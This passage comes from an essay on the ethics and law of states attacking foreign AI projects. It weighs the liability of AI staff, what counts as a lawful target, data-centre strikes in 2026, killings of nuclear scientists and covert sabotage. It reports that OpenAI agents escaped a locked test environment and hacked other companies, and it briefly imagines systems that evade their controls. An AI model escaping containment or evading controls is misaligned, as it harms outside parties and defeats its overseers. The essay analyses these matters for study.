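Thousands of people contribute to a frontier system, and most of them could leave without stopping it. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, shows why such small contributions are a problem for McMahan, who wants to allow the killing of nearly all soldiers on an unjust side but almost none of its civilians. Many soldiers contribute very little. A large American aircraft carrier has more than 5,500 crew and at most about eighty aircraft, so most of the crew do jobs such as cooking, repair and supply. Civilians also contribute, by paying taxes or teaching a future gunner mathematics. If a small contribution is enough to make someone liable, a great many civilians are liable. If it is not, many soldiers are not liable, and attackers cannot tell from the air which ones are.

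An AI company raises the same problem as the aircraft carrier. If the bar for liability is low enough to include the junior engineer, it is hard to exclude the taxpayer or the lecturer who taught her to program, and if it is high enough to protect the taxpayer, it probably protects the engineer too. Lazar thinks minimal responsibility is "an inadequate basis for liability to be killed", because death is far too severe a response to an innocent mistake. On that view, all five people keep their right to life as long as they have acted reasonably.

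McMahan argues that liability comes in degrees. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, measures it by multiplying the harm a person threatens by her share of responsibility for it. If the careful driver is 5% responsible, he is liable only to what a fully culpable person would be liable to for threatening something 5% as bad as death, perhaps a broken wrist, so killing him would exceed his liability. But suppose a woman transports explosives with every precaution, and they are about to kill twenty people. If she is also 5% responsible, her share amounts to one death, so Bazargan thinks she is liable to be killed.

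Discounting people's liability by how responsible they are is meant to protect those who are barely responsible, but it would protect almost nobody at a company whose AI project would kill billions. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to a run that would kill 8 billion. Each person's share is 800,000 deaths, so a junior engineer who is 5% responsible for her share would answer for the equivalent of 40,000 deaths. Bazargan notes that simply adding up harms to different people is only one possible method. It seems better to let liability depend mainly on what the engineer did. The number of lives at stake would still count in a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming people who keep their right not to be harmed.

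People who make small contributions to a harm are not always innocent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man offers $20 to anyone who will help him drown a victim in a bathtub. A hundred and ten people each pour in a litre of water, although a hundred litres would be enough. It seems that the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape, even though no single litre makes a difference. Bazargan similarly holds that people who cooperate towards a common goal share responsibility for what the others do. But the company's employees have joined a plan to build a product, whereas the people at the bathtub can see the victim and have joined a plan to kill him.

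### Believing that the work makes AI safer

The safety researcher thinks she is protecting people, but McMahan argues that a good motive does not remove liability. He considers an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to the scene of an accident. If the driver's motive removed liability, we would have to decide whether the same is true of someone driving a child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet, and McMahan finds no principled place to draw the line.

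McMahan does think that people cannot become liable by doing what is justified in light of all the facts. So whether the researcher is liable depends on the effects of her work. If the company would have started the run anyway and her tests led it to fix some faults, she made the disaster less likely. If her reassuring report persuaded a hesitant board to approve the run, she helped cause the disaster. She might never find out which happened.

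Critics of McMahan's view offer a stronger defense of the researcher. They change the story of the mistaken twin so that the woman believes a child-killer is coming for her own child. A parent in that position seems obliged to use force, and it is unfair for her to lose her right to life by doing what she must do given her evidence. A researcher who expects a careless person to replace her if she resigns could feel the same obligation to stay.

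Quong's account also favours the researcher. She accepts a small risk because she thinks it prevents a larger one, and reasoning this way does not deny that the people at risk have rights. The philosopher David Clark considers this a defect, because it protects anyone who wrongly believes that the harm they do is the lesser evil. An executive could say that a careful company must build the system before a careless one does. That might be true, but she also profits from believing it, so she has more reason than the researcher to seek out people who disagree.

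The table applies the four accounts to killing, on the assumption that the run really is dangerous and everyone has acted reasonably.

| Person | Causal account | Responsibility account | Moral status account | Culpability account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Probably liable | Liable | Depends on whether frontier training is a justified practice | Not liable |
| Safety researcher | Unclear | Liable if her work helped the run go ahead | Probably not liable | Not liable |
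| Junior engineer | Unclear | Slightly responsible, so perhaps liable only to lesser harm | Depends on whether frontier training is a justified practice | Not liable |
| Electrician | Unclear | Not liable unless he could foresee the danger | Not liable | Not liable |
| Taxpayer | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

### When there may be no threat

A would not know that the run was dangerous, yet on McMahan's account people are liable only if they are causally responsible for a real threat. In his example, two careful drivers impose the same risk on each other, but when one car goes out of control, only its driver is liable. If B's run would have ended harmlessly, nobody in the data centre was liable to be killed, however careless they had been.

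Like the woman who attacks the innocent twin, A's pilots would then have reasonable evidence but be wrong, and on McMahan's account they would be liable to defensive harm themselves. Even if A were 90% sure of each of the four claims it needs to prove, it would be taking about a one-in-three chance of attacking people who threatened nobody.

B's employees might argue that A's companies run the same risks, but the example of the two drivers also weakens this defence. Once a system in B has escaped control and is threatening people in A, those responsible are not protected because A took similar risks. Before that, the two countries are like drivers on the same road, neither of whom is entitled to kill the other.

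Ferzan's account extends to people who knowingly or recklessly lead others to believe that they are about to kill without justification, even if the threat is false. An executive who announced that her company would soon release an uncontrollable system, to frighten A into making concessions, might meet this condition even if no such system existed. An executive who exaggerated in a pitch to investors would not, unless she realized that foreign governments might take the pitch as evidence that she was willing to kill.

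### What the developers know

Many AI developers have said publicly that they see a danger. In a July statement, employees, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive said that this had forced the company to pause training. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal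 models could be released safely.

Knowledge of this kind makes no difference on Thomson's account, but it matters on most of the others. For McMahan, it can make an unforeseeable danger foreseeable, and a person who carries on despite clear evidence may become culpable and liable to greater harm. For Ferzan, it could turn a reasonable mistake into recklessness. Quong disagrees that fault affects how much harm a person is liable to. He compares two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of them under mild pressure from others, and thinks their victims may use equal force against each.

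The July letter is weak evidence of recklessness, however. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it asked for preparations for future coordination, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories were worried about automated AI development in general and did not necessarily think their own company's next run would be disastrous. They resemble drivers who campaign for a speed limit while still driving to work. They were trying to get governments to reduce a risk, whereas recklessness involves disregarding one. Willison (2026) describes their concern as partly about competitive pressure, which one company could not remove by stopping alone.

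Mills's report is closer to evidence about particular systems, but it concerns whether to release them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. A could not infer from anonymous interviews what any one engineer had seen. Showing recklessness would require much more specific knowledge. For example, if the executive had read test results showing that the system evaded its controls and then approved a larger run, she would have done something culpable. The electrician would not have, even if he had seen the headlines.

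There is also a practical reason not to treat employees' warnings as confessions. If speaking about danger made employees more vulnerable to attack, they would have a reason to keep quiet, and A would lose warnings from the people best placed to report a failed safeguard.

### Harming people who are not liable

A could concede that the workers are not liable and argue that killing them is the lesser evil. The usual example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Because that one person has not lost any rights, the good achieved must be much greater than the harm. There is no agreed ratio, but Bazargan uses ten lives saved for each person killed as an illustration.

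Suppose, as before, that a strike would save 8 million lives in expectation, and that A must save ten lives for each one it takes. If the strike killed 200 workers and had no other effects, it would save 40,000 expected lives for each death, far more than required. But most of the people who would die in a resulting war are not liable either. If the strike carried a 1.6% risk of a war that kills 500 million people, the expected deaths from war would equal the lives saved. To meet the ten-to-one requirement, that risk would have to be below 0.16%. A could reply that B would be responsible for the deaths caused by its retaliation, but A would have foreseen them.

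The justification also requires good evidence. Lister thinks civilians are almost never culpable enough to be targets, so even putting them at risk requires very high certainty that nothing else would avert a grave harm. The ratio in A's favour comes from multiplying a very large number by a small and uncertain probability, so it doesn't provide that certainty.

Many philosophers also think an attacker owes compensation to people harmed as the lesser evil, because they keep claims that liable people lose. A would owe this compensation to the electrician's family even if the reviewers found that the strike had prevented a catastrophe, whereas Buchanan and Keohane's penalty applies only if A was wrong. Any money that A placed in escrow should therefore cover such families whatever the reviewers find.

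The victims may also be allowed to fight back. McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war whose bombs will kill civilians living across the border in a neutral country. He thinks the pilot is justified in dropping the bombs, the civilians are justified in shooting him down, and outsiders should not intervene on either side. If B's workers were like these civilians, they would do nothing wrong by defending the data centre against a justified attack by A.

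### Destroying work and property

Stopping the run is much easier to justify than killing the people who work on it. Even if the junior engineer is liable only to a harm like a broken wrist, losing several months of work is probably no worse than that. Some philosophers define liability more broadly, as a duty to bear a burden whether or not the person has done anything to lose a right, in the way that people are liable to pay taxes. B's company could likewise have a duty to accept an interruption while others examined a credible danger, just as a ship's owner may have to accept quarantine although nobody on board is to blame.

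McMahan's view of proportionality also favours milder methods against blameless people. Lazar illustrates it with a thief who is stealing a vase. The owner can break a bottle over his head, which is certain to work, kick his shins, which may fail, or tackle him, which will work but bruise her. She may use the bottle if he is culpable, but if he is barely responsible, she should try the kick or accept the bruise. A could therefore owe it to B's developers to try disruption that might fail, or to accept some loss itself by offering to suspend its own training run. Lazar objects that soldiers cannot share harm like this, because nobody can be partly killed. That objection does not apply to lost computing time and money, which can be shared.

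McMahan holds that people cannot be liable to unnecessary harm. On that view, AI developers are not liable to be killed if disrupting their work would be enough. Killing an engineer would also rarely stop a project that thousands of others could continue. Even when a person is liable to harm, that does not authorize just anyone to inflict it. A private individual who attacked an AI researcher would be acting without authority, and the attack would be unnecessary.

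Destroying property can also harm the data centre's other customers. If a hospital kept its records on the same machines, its patients would not be liable on any of the four accounts. A would need a lesser-evil justification for harming them and would owe them compensation.

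## Are AI researchers and data centres legitimate targets?

In war, the lawfulness of a target depends mostly on its military role, so a military lawyer advising state A would not begin with the moral liability of the executive or the electrician. Attackers may destroy a building if it helps the enemy to fight, and may kill people who belong to the enemy's armed forces or take part in the fighting. Carelessness that endangers millions does not by itself make a civilian a lawful target.

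These rules belong to the law of armed conflict, which would apply from A's first missile because that missile would begin an armed conflict with B. They bind aggressor and victim equally, so a state can hit a lawful target and still violate the UN Charter, or act in lawful self-defence and still commit a war crime.

### Which buildings count as military

Attackers may aim only at military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines these as objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action through their nature, location, use or intended use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing them, in whole or in part, must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the Protocol, but according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the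 Amazon Data Centers*, states universally accept this definition.

A target must meet both halves of the definition. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt stresses that attackers must assess each building separately, so A could not declare B's whole AI industry a target. "Use" refers to a building's current function, and "purpose" to what the enemy intends to do with it. To rely on purpose, A would need evidence good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that B's forces will use the site. Worst-case assumptions are not enough, and when in doubt attackers must presume that a building is civilian.

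If B's company is training a system for paying customers, its training centre is a civilian object, however dangerous the system may be. An accidental loss of control is not military action by anyone, and preventing one is hard to describe as a military advantage. A's best moral argument, the fear of such an accident, is therefore a very weak legal argument. A would have a stronger legal case if it feared domination by B and could show that B's armed forces were going to use the system. Even then, the site would have to be doing military work now or be about to, and having trained a military model in the past would not be enough.

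Iran's enrichment plants were easier to classify as civilian or military than AI data centres are. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) argues that the plants were lawful targets because Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the 3–5% that civilian reactors usually need. An attacker has no similar measurement to tell whether a training run is civilian or military.

Chip plants resemble the warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Ukraine began bombing these warehouses in July 2026, and its president said they supplied parts for drones. Schmitt explains that a warehouse of ordinary electronics stays civilian if the army might merely buy some of them, but becomes a military objective if it regularly passes components to the army. By the same reasoning, a plant that makes chips for phones and commercial servers is civilian, while one with steady military orders may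 not be. The United States also allows attacks on objects that sustain a war financially, which might include a plant whose exports help pay for the war. Schmitt and most states reject this view, since almost any productive business would then be a legitimate target.

A power station that supplies a military command post is a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. A station that supplies only a civilian AI data centre and other civilian customers is not, because it contributes nothing to military action. Nuclear power stations have additional protection. If an attack on one could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, states that have joined the Protocol may carry it out only in very narrow circumstances. Other states must take particular care in any attack.

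### Hospitals and banks on a military cloud

Suppose B's army runs its war planning on a cloud site that also stores hospital records and bank accounts. Lawyers call such a site dual-use. If the army's use of the building meets the definition of a military objective, the building is one, however much civilians also use it. If the site has several separate buildings, only those in military use lose their protection.

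A would still have to compare the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and call off the attack if the civilian harm was excessive. Governments disagree about what to include. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military, so they would not count the bank's ruined servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, would count them, and would expect A to use a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation, where feasible.

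On both views, A must count the patients who would foreseeably die when the hospital lost its systems. It need not count the inconvenience to people who cannot use their bank cards, unless this leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. A might struggle to judge either, because outsiders rarely know which services a particular data centre hosts.

The comparison also has no obvious place for the lives A hopes to save by preventing an accident, because saving them is not a military advantage. The limits have to apply to every army, including those that are wrong about the importance of their cause, even though leaving out these lives may seem perverse when the stakes are so high.

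Like all states, B must also take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from attack. Klonowska and Schmitt point out in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine the risk to civilians once war begins. B could keep military work off the servers that hospitals use. Putting frontier training in a remote, separate building, as MAIM's proponents recommend, would also protect civilians, though it would make the training centre easier to single out.

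### The data centre attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, reportedly by a drone that struck nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

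Fortune (2026) reported that the attacks interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered using backups or copies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

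Iranian media said that Iran attacked to identify the centres' role in "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military does run some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has published evidence that it used these sites, and it generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) concludes that the attacks were probably war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the attack on the Emirati centres was very likely unlawful. Just Security's analysis reaches no verdict because the facts are not public, but it points out that an attacker must establish a site's military role before attacking. The explanation that Iran attacked to identify that role is therefore strong evidence against Iran.

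The United States and Israel also hit data centres. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, civil society organizations reported strikes on at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Such a link might make that site a military objective, but Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge.

In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, and a strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). A strike three days later interrupted several television channels. Russia's defence ministry said that the centres processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, then posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" (Meduza, 2026, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data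 centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*). If the centres did process military intelligence, they may have been military objectives, but Russia would still have had to weigh the harm to civilians.

Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres run by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers, and people across Russia had trouble sending email, booking taxis and making payments. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that airport websites and glucose monitors were also affected, and that organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova rely on some Yandex services. Ukraine later hit centres used by the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte. Repairs could take months or years, according to experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

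President Volodymyr Zelensky explained the Yandex strikes as retaliation, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind." Retaliation alone is a poor legal defence, because Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each data centre was contributing to Russia's military action. It might be able to, but Zelensky's public explanation did not address this.

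The Yandex strikes come closest to an attack on AI development, because the sites housed three supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models. Their American-designed chips would be hard for Russia to replace. But Russia is years behind the leading AI countries, and neither Ukraine, Iran nor Russia claimed to be preventing an AI catastrophe. All three were already at war, so their attacks are not precedents for a strike by A in peacetime. They do show how many uninvolved people such a strike could affect if B's company trained its models on the same sites that served its customers.

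### When civilians lose their protection

Soldiers are lawful targets whatever their duties, so a scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target too. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of the Protocol. In 2009, after years of meetings with experts, the ICRC proposed that an act must pass three tests to count as direct participation:

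- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a warring party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that are protected from attack.
- Direct causation: the act causes this harm directly, or is an integral part of a military operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause this harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

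Suppose A and B are already at war, and a researcher in B is training a commercial system that will escape and kill millions of people. Her work might pass the first test. It would fail the second on the ICRC's reading, which requires the harm to follow in a single causal step. That reading excludes most scientific research and weapons design. Her work would fail the third test, belligerent nexus, on any reading, because she is not trying to help B against A. Her recklessness may matter a great deal to her moral liability, but it does not create that nexus.

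A could not lawfully target her at home, but an attack on a building that was a military objective could still lawfully kill her if she was inside. A would have to count her death as civilian harm and take feasible precautions to avoid it, for instance by attacking when few people were at work.

### Killing outside an armed conflict

In peacetime, A would have to follow human rights law, which is much stricter about killing than the law of war, under which a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily. Police must try to arrest even a murderer, and principles that a UN congress adopted in 1990 allow them to use firearms with intent to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

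The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar standard after British soldiers shot three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar in 1988. The soldiers believed that the three were about to detonate a car bomb, but the suspects were not carrying a weapon or a detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest. It still ruled, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border and had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

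A's case against B's researcher would be far weaker, since she is not planning to hurt anyone and the feared harm may be months away. Some governments, including the United States, deny that the Covenant protects foreigners outside their own territory, but killing her in B would still violate B's sovereignty. The right to life still applies in wartime, but the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. A could not fairly claim those looser rules by assassinating a researcher and then announcing that a war had begun.

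### Iran's nuclear scientists

Attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, in some cases by attaching magnetic bombs to their cars from motorcycles. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, often called the father of Iran's nuclear weapons programme, was killed in November 2020 when a remote-controlled machine gun fired on his car. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), also by Schmitt, attributes these killings to Israel. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, said that targeted killing abroad outside an armed conflict violates human rights law.

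In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iranian nuclear scientists. At least 14 were believed killed, according to Georgia Tech, and some died at home with members of their families. Israel's legal argument, printed in the journal JUSTICE (2026), is that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and that the scientists were lawful targets. It says some served in the armed forces, while others worked for a defence ministry organization on developing and assembling nuclear weapons for use against Israel and had expertise essential to the project. Iran says that they were civilians.

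Schmitt took part in the ICRC's expert meetings and is fairly sympathetic to Israel. He argues that a nuclear weapon harms an enemy's military position even if nobody uses it, because the enemy must plan around it, and that scientists who knowingly work on one also meet the test of belligerent nexus. He thinks causation should depend on how critical a person's work is to military success, and cites a footnote in the ICRC's guidance that records doubts about protecting nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War. Schmitt leans towards thinking the killings were lawful, but says he lacks the facts to decide.

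Critics reply that the ICRC's experts agreed to protect workers in munitions factories, whose shells may reach the front within weeks, so it would be odd to give less protection to someone designing a bomb that does not yet exist. The Völkerrechtsblog article concludes that the civilian scientists kept their protection and that killing them deliberately was a war crime. It describes the American view, that key weapons scientists can be targets, as a minority position.

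The critics' reading of "direct" is more natural, and Israel's case is doubtful even on Schmitt's reading. His analysis assumes that the scientists were important to the rapid development of a weapon. American intelligence agencies had reported three months before the strikes that Iran was not building one, so Israel's case depends largely on its own evidence, which outsiders have not been able to check.

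Defenders of such killings also argue that a scientist who chooses to build a nuclear weapon for an aggressive government may be more responsible for the danger than a conscript, whom enemy soldiers may lawfully kill. They add that killing a few experts might spare thousands of people a war. In June 2025, however, Israel killed the scientists as part of a bombing campaign, not as an alternative to one. The argument about responsibility also doesn't justify harming the scientists' families, who had done nothing. Colleagues or documents may preserve much of what the dead men knew.

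The argument also applies to every country that builds such weapons. It would have allowed Germany to assassinate the physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, and would allow Iran to kill weapons scientists in Israel. Two days after Israel's attack on Iran began, an Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, an Israeli research centre.

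### From weapons scientists to AI staff

The case for killing weapons scientists rests on the purpose of their work, their importance and the existence of a war. A commercial AI project in peacetime does not have a weapons purpose, and there is no war. Schmitt himself says that research makes someone a target only if it aims at producing or using a weapon, not merely because it turns out to help a weapons programme. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model for office workers does not meet this condition, even if an army later buys access to the model. The ICRC adds that people who are wholly unaware of their part in the fighting do not meet it either, which would protect the electrician.

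An AI researcher's importance is also harder to show. Israel claimed that each scientist had exceptional and necessary expertise, whereas colleagues could replace most people at a frontier AI company. A few leaders may be hard to replace, but that alone does not make their work part of a war.

The comparison is closer if A and B are already at war and B's armed forces are running a secret project to build superintelligence so that they can disarm their rivals. The scientists in charge would know the purpose of their work, and success might change the balance of power as much as a nuclear weapon would. Under Schmitt's approach, A might lawfully target the most important scientists. Under the ICRC's, they would remain protected unless they belonged to the armed forces or their work was integral to a particular military operation.

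Civilian engineers who help run AI systems during combat are at greater risk. UNIDIR expects that armies may need technicians from private companies at or near the front, and asks whether operating a dual-use data centre could count as direct participation in hostilities. Someone who adjusts a targeting system during an attack is much closer to the fighting than someone who trained the underlying model a year earlier.

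A government that wants a wider rule would have to accept that it also covers its own companies. Amazon, Google and Meta all work with the Pentagon (The Intercept, 2026). If supplying technology that an army finds useful were enough to make a company's researchers targets, B could claim the right to kill American engineers. Iran has already listed the regional offices of technology companies among its targets.

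## Can covert sabotage be legitimate?

Sabotage that ruins a training run without hurting anyone avoids most of the objections to bombing a data centre or killing its staff. But it raises a new objection, because state A would normally hide what it had done, and nobody can hold a government accountable for an operation it denies.

### What the publicity condition forbids

The publicity condition requires that a coercive policy could be openly stated and defended to those it affects. Its classic source is Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant holds that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose or turn everyone against it.

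Kant considers a case close to A's, in which weaker states ask whether they may jointly attack a neighbour that has grown formidable but has not yet harmed them. He thinks they may not, because announcing such a policy would lead the stronger power to strike first, bringing on the evil they feared. Mazarr has a similar worry about MAIM, that a state expecting sabotage has a reason to finish its project sooner.

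Kant's publicity test applies to the policy behind an operation, so the operation itself can be secret as long as the policy could be public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a state that can announce that it raids the mafia but cannot announce the date of a raid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work as one precedent for sabotaging AI projects. The Allies were openly at war with Germany, so they hid only when and how they would attack. A government that sabotages a foreign company in peacetime while denying that it ever does so is hiding the policy too.

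Whether A's policy passes the test depends largely on how specific it is. "We will sabotage this company's training run in March" fails because, as with the date of the police raid, disclosing the plan would defeat it. A policy of doing "whatever prevents a catastrophe" passes easily but is too vague to be informative. David Luban discussed this problem in a 1996 essay on the publicity principle, and the encyclopedia concludes that Kant offers no way to fix the right level of detail. For sabotage, a reasonable level would be enough detail for other governments to object. A would have to state what sort of project it might sabotage, what evidence it would require, what broad types of method it would use, and who would decide.

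Luban also suggests that the failure of an announced policy is a sign of injustice only if people would frustrate it for morally good reasons. If A announced its criteria and B's company responded by hiding a reckless project, that would not count against A, just as the gangsters' flight does not count against the police. But if uninvolved countries stopped buying A's software because they feared hidden tampering, that would count against A, since they would have good reason to protect themselves.

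An unjust policy can also work even when it is made public. Kant points out that someone powerful enough doesn't need to hide his plans. A superpower could announce that it would sabotage every rival's AI project while continuing its own, and nobody might be able to stop it.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, asked for more than Kant did. He wanted people to know the rules of a just society, and to know that others know them. The rules should be clear enough for people to tell what they require, and people should be able to see whether others generally comply. Rawls was writing about the citizens of one country, so applying his view to A and B stretches it. But if A publishes a careful policy and then refuses to discuss any operation, it fails his last requirement, because nobody can tell whether A is following the policy.

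The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected the whole approach. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their consequences, and he thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. He added that this opinion should be kept fairly secret. A's officials might believe that one hidden act of sabotage would save millions of lives, provided no other government learned that such acts were allowed. *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the view that moral rules must be suitable for teaching to everyone and for justifying one's conduct to others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have pressed an objection like Sidgwick's against that view.

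Luban answers that leaders may overrule the public only if they know better than the public, and the ways countries choose their leaders do not ensure that they do. The unilateralist's curse strengthens this answer in A's case, because the government most convinced that it must act secretly is probably the one that has most overestimated the danger. Zinkin (2016) goes further and finds in Kant a duty to be open about one's maxims even when others behave badly. Actual openness has a practical advantage over asking whether a policy could be public, since officials who only imagine the public's reaction will tend to imagine a favourable one.

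### Fewer deaths and less escalation

Covert sabotage can spare many lives, as a comparison of Stuxnet with the bombing of Iran suggests. Secrecy may also make a wider war less likely. In *Secret wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that rival powers often conceal each other's covert operations because both want to keep a conflict limited. His main example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), American intelligence estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. The American government did not disclose this for about half a century.

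Carson argues that both governments kept silent to avoid two dangers. If the public had known, hawks in Washington could have demanded retaliation that neither government wanted. Openly breaking a war's limits also suggests to the enemy that one no longer cares about those limits. By intervening secretly, the Soviet Union showed that it was serious about Korea but did not want a direct war with the United States. The United States showed the same restraint by keeping the secret. Israel's silence after bombing al-Kibar probably had a similar effect on Syria.

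It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with E-International Relations, Carson limits the theory to outside powers intervening in a limited war, and says that states often have other reasons for secrecy in peacetime. The Soviet pilots in Korea destroyed nothing in the United States, whereas A would be ruining a project on B's own territory that B might consider vital. B's leaders might keep quiet to avoid pressure to retaliate, but they would still have lost the project and might retaliate in secret.

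Carson also concedes that this kind of collusion creates a moral hazard. A government that expects its rival to keep quiet risks less by intervening and may therefore intervene more often. A also could not be sure that the sabotage would stay secret. Winter-Levy notes that satellite images, social media and private investigators now expose many covert operations, as security researchers exposed Stuxnet. Customers and investors would also demand to know why B's company was late with its system.

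### Whom the secrecy deceives

Carson finds that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions. If so, A's secrecy would do little to hide the sabotage from B's government. It would mainly deceive the people who could object, namely A's own citizens and legislators and the governments of other countries. Nobody outside a small group would test the evidence beforehand and, as with Stuxnet, no impartial body could review the operation afterwards.

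Denial also hinders the development of international law. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as the state practice from which customary international law develops. Even if A carefully sabotaged a dangerous project, its conduct could not help establish a better rule if A denied it.

Winter-Levy asks how we should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public because they reasonably want to avoid a wider war. A few months of silence while B's leaders decide how to respond seems defensible if A's leaders are committed to admitting the operation later. If they deny it permanently, citizens can never judge what their government did.

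Deniability also makes it hard to clear the innocent. If a third country or a criminal group sabotaged B's project, B might blame A, and A's denial would not help because A would deny it even if guilty. B might also blame A for ordinary accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of large training runs suffer a serious unexplained failure when nobody interferes, and that sabotage looks exactly like such a failure. If A sabotages one run in a hundred, it causes only about 9% of the failures. But if B's leaders believe that A sabotages one run in ten, they will conclude that any given failure is slightly more likely than not to be sabotage.

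MAIM gives B's leaders a reason to believe that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to know the escalation steps in advance, but one of those steps is covert sabotage. In principle, a state can announce a policy of sabotage and keep each operation secret, as Kant's test allows. In practice, once A has announced the policy, B will suspect A whenever a run fails, and the secrecy will keep B from finding out whether it is right.

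Secrecy also weakens the deterrent. If B's engineers think a ruined run was their own mistake, they will fix the supposed fault and start again. A could privately tell B's government about the sabotage, which would make the warning clear and leave B's leaders free not to retaliate, but everyone else would still be deceived. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable regime of mutual threats would require each side to have enough visibility and capacity for sabotage. A would struggle to prove its capacity, because B could defend against any method A revealed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word". A new minister in B, or a general who never saw the private message, could mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

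### Tampering with the system

Secretly altering an AI system carries risks that stopping its training run does not. Interference meant to make the system less capable could also weaken the safeguards its developers had built, or leave faults that their tests were not designed to find. The developers would then be relying on safety results for a system they no longer understood. If they found the tampering, they might shut out external testers for fear that they were spies.

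If A's just cause is fear of losing control of AI, tampering of this kind works against that cause. Fear that B will use its AI to dominate others gives A a better motive for spoiling the system, but hospitals and businesses in B, and users in other countries, might come to depend on it. A would put them at risk without their knowledge, so they could not protect themselves.

The publicity condition most clearly rules out corrupting AI systems that the public would go on to use. A government could announce that it might interrupt certain training runs, and some other governments might accept that, but it could hardly announce this. Everyone who bought software from A's companies would object, with good reason. An acceptable sabotage policy would therefore rule out hidden changes to any system that people may later use, and require A to warn B at once if an operation caused such a change by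 accident.

Sabotage can also damage trust that the two countries will need later. Kant argued that states at war should avoid acts that would make mutual confidence impossible once peace returned, such as inciting treason in the enemy state. Recruiting a safety engineer to betray her employer comes close to inciting treason. B's companies would then have reason to distrust their own safety staff, and B would have less reason to accept foreign inspectors.

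### The drone proposal as a model

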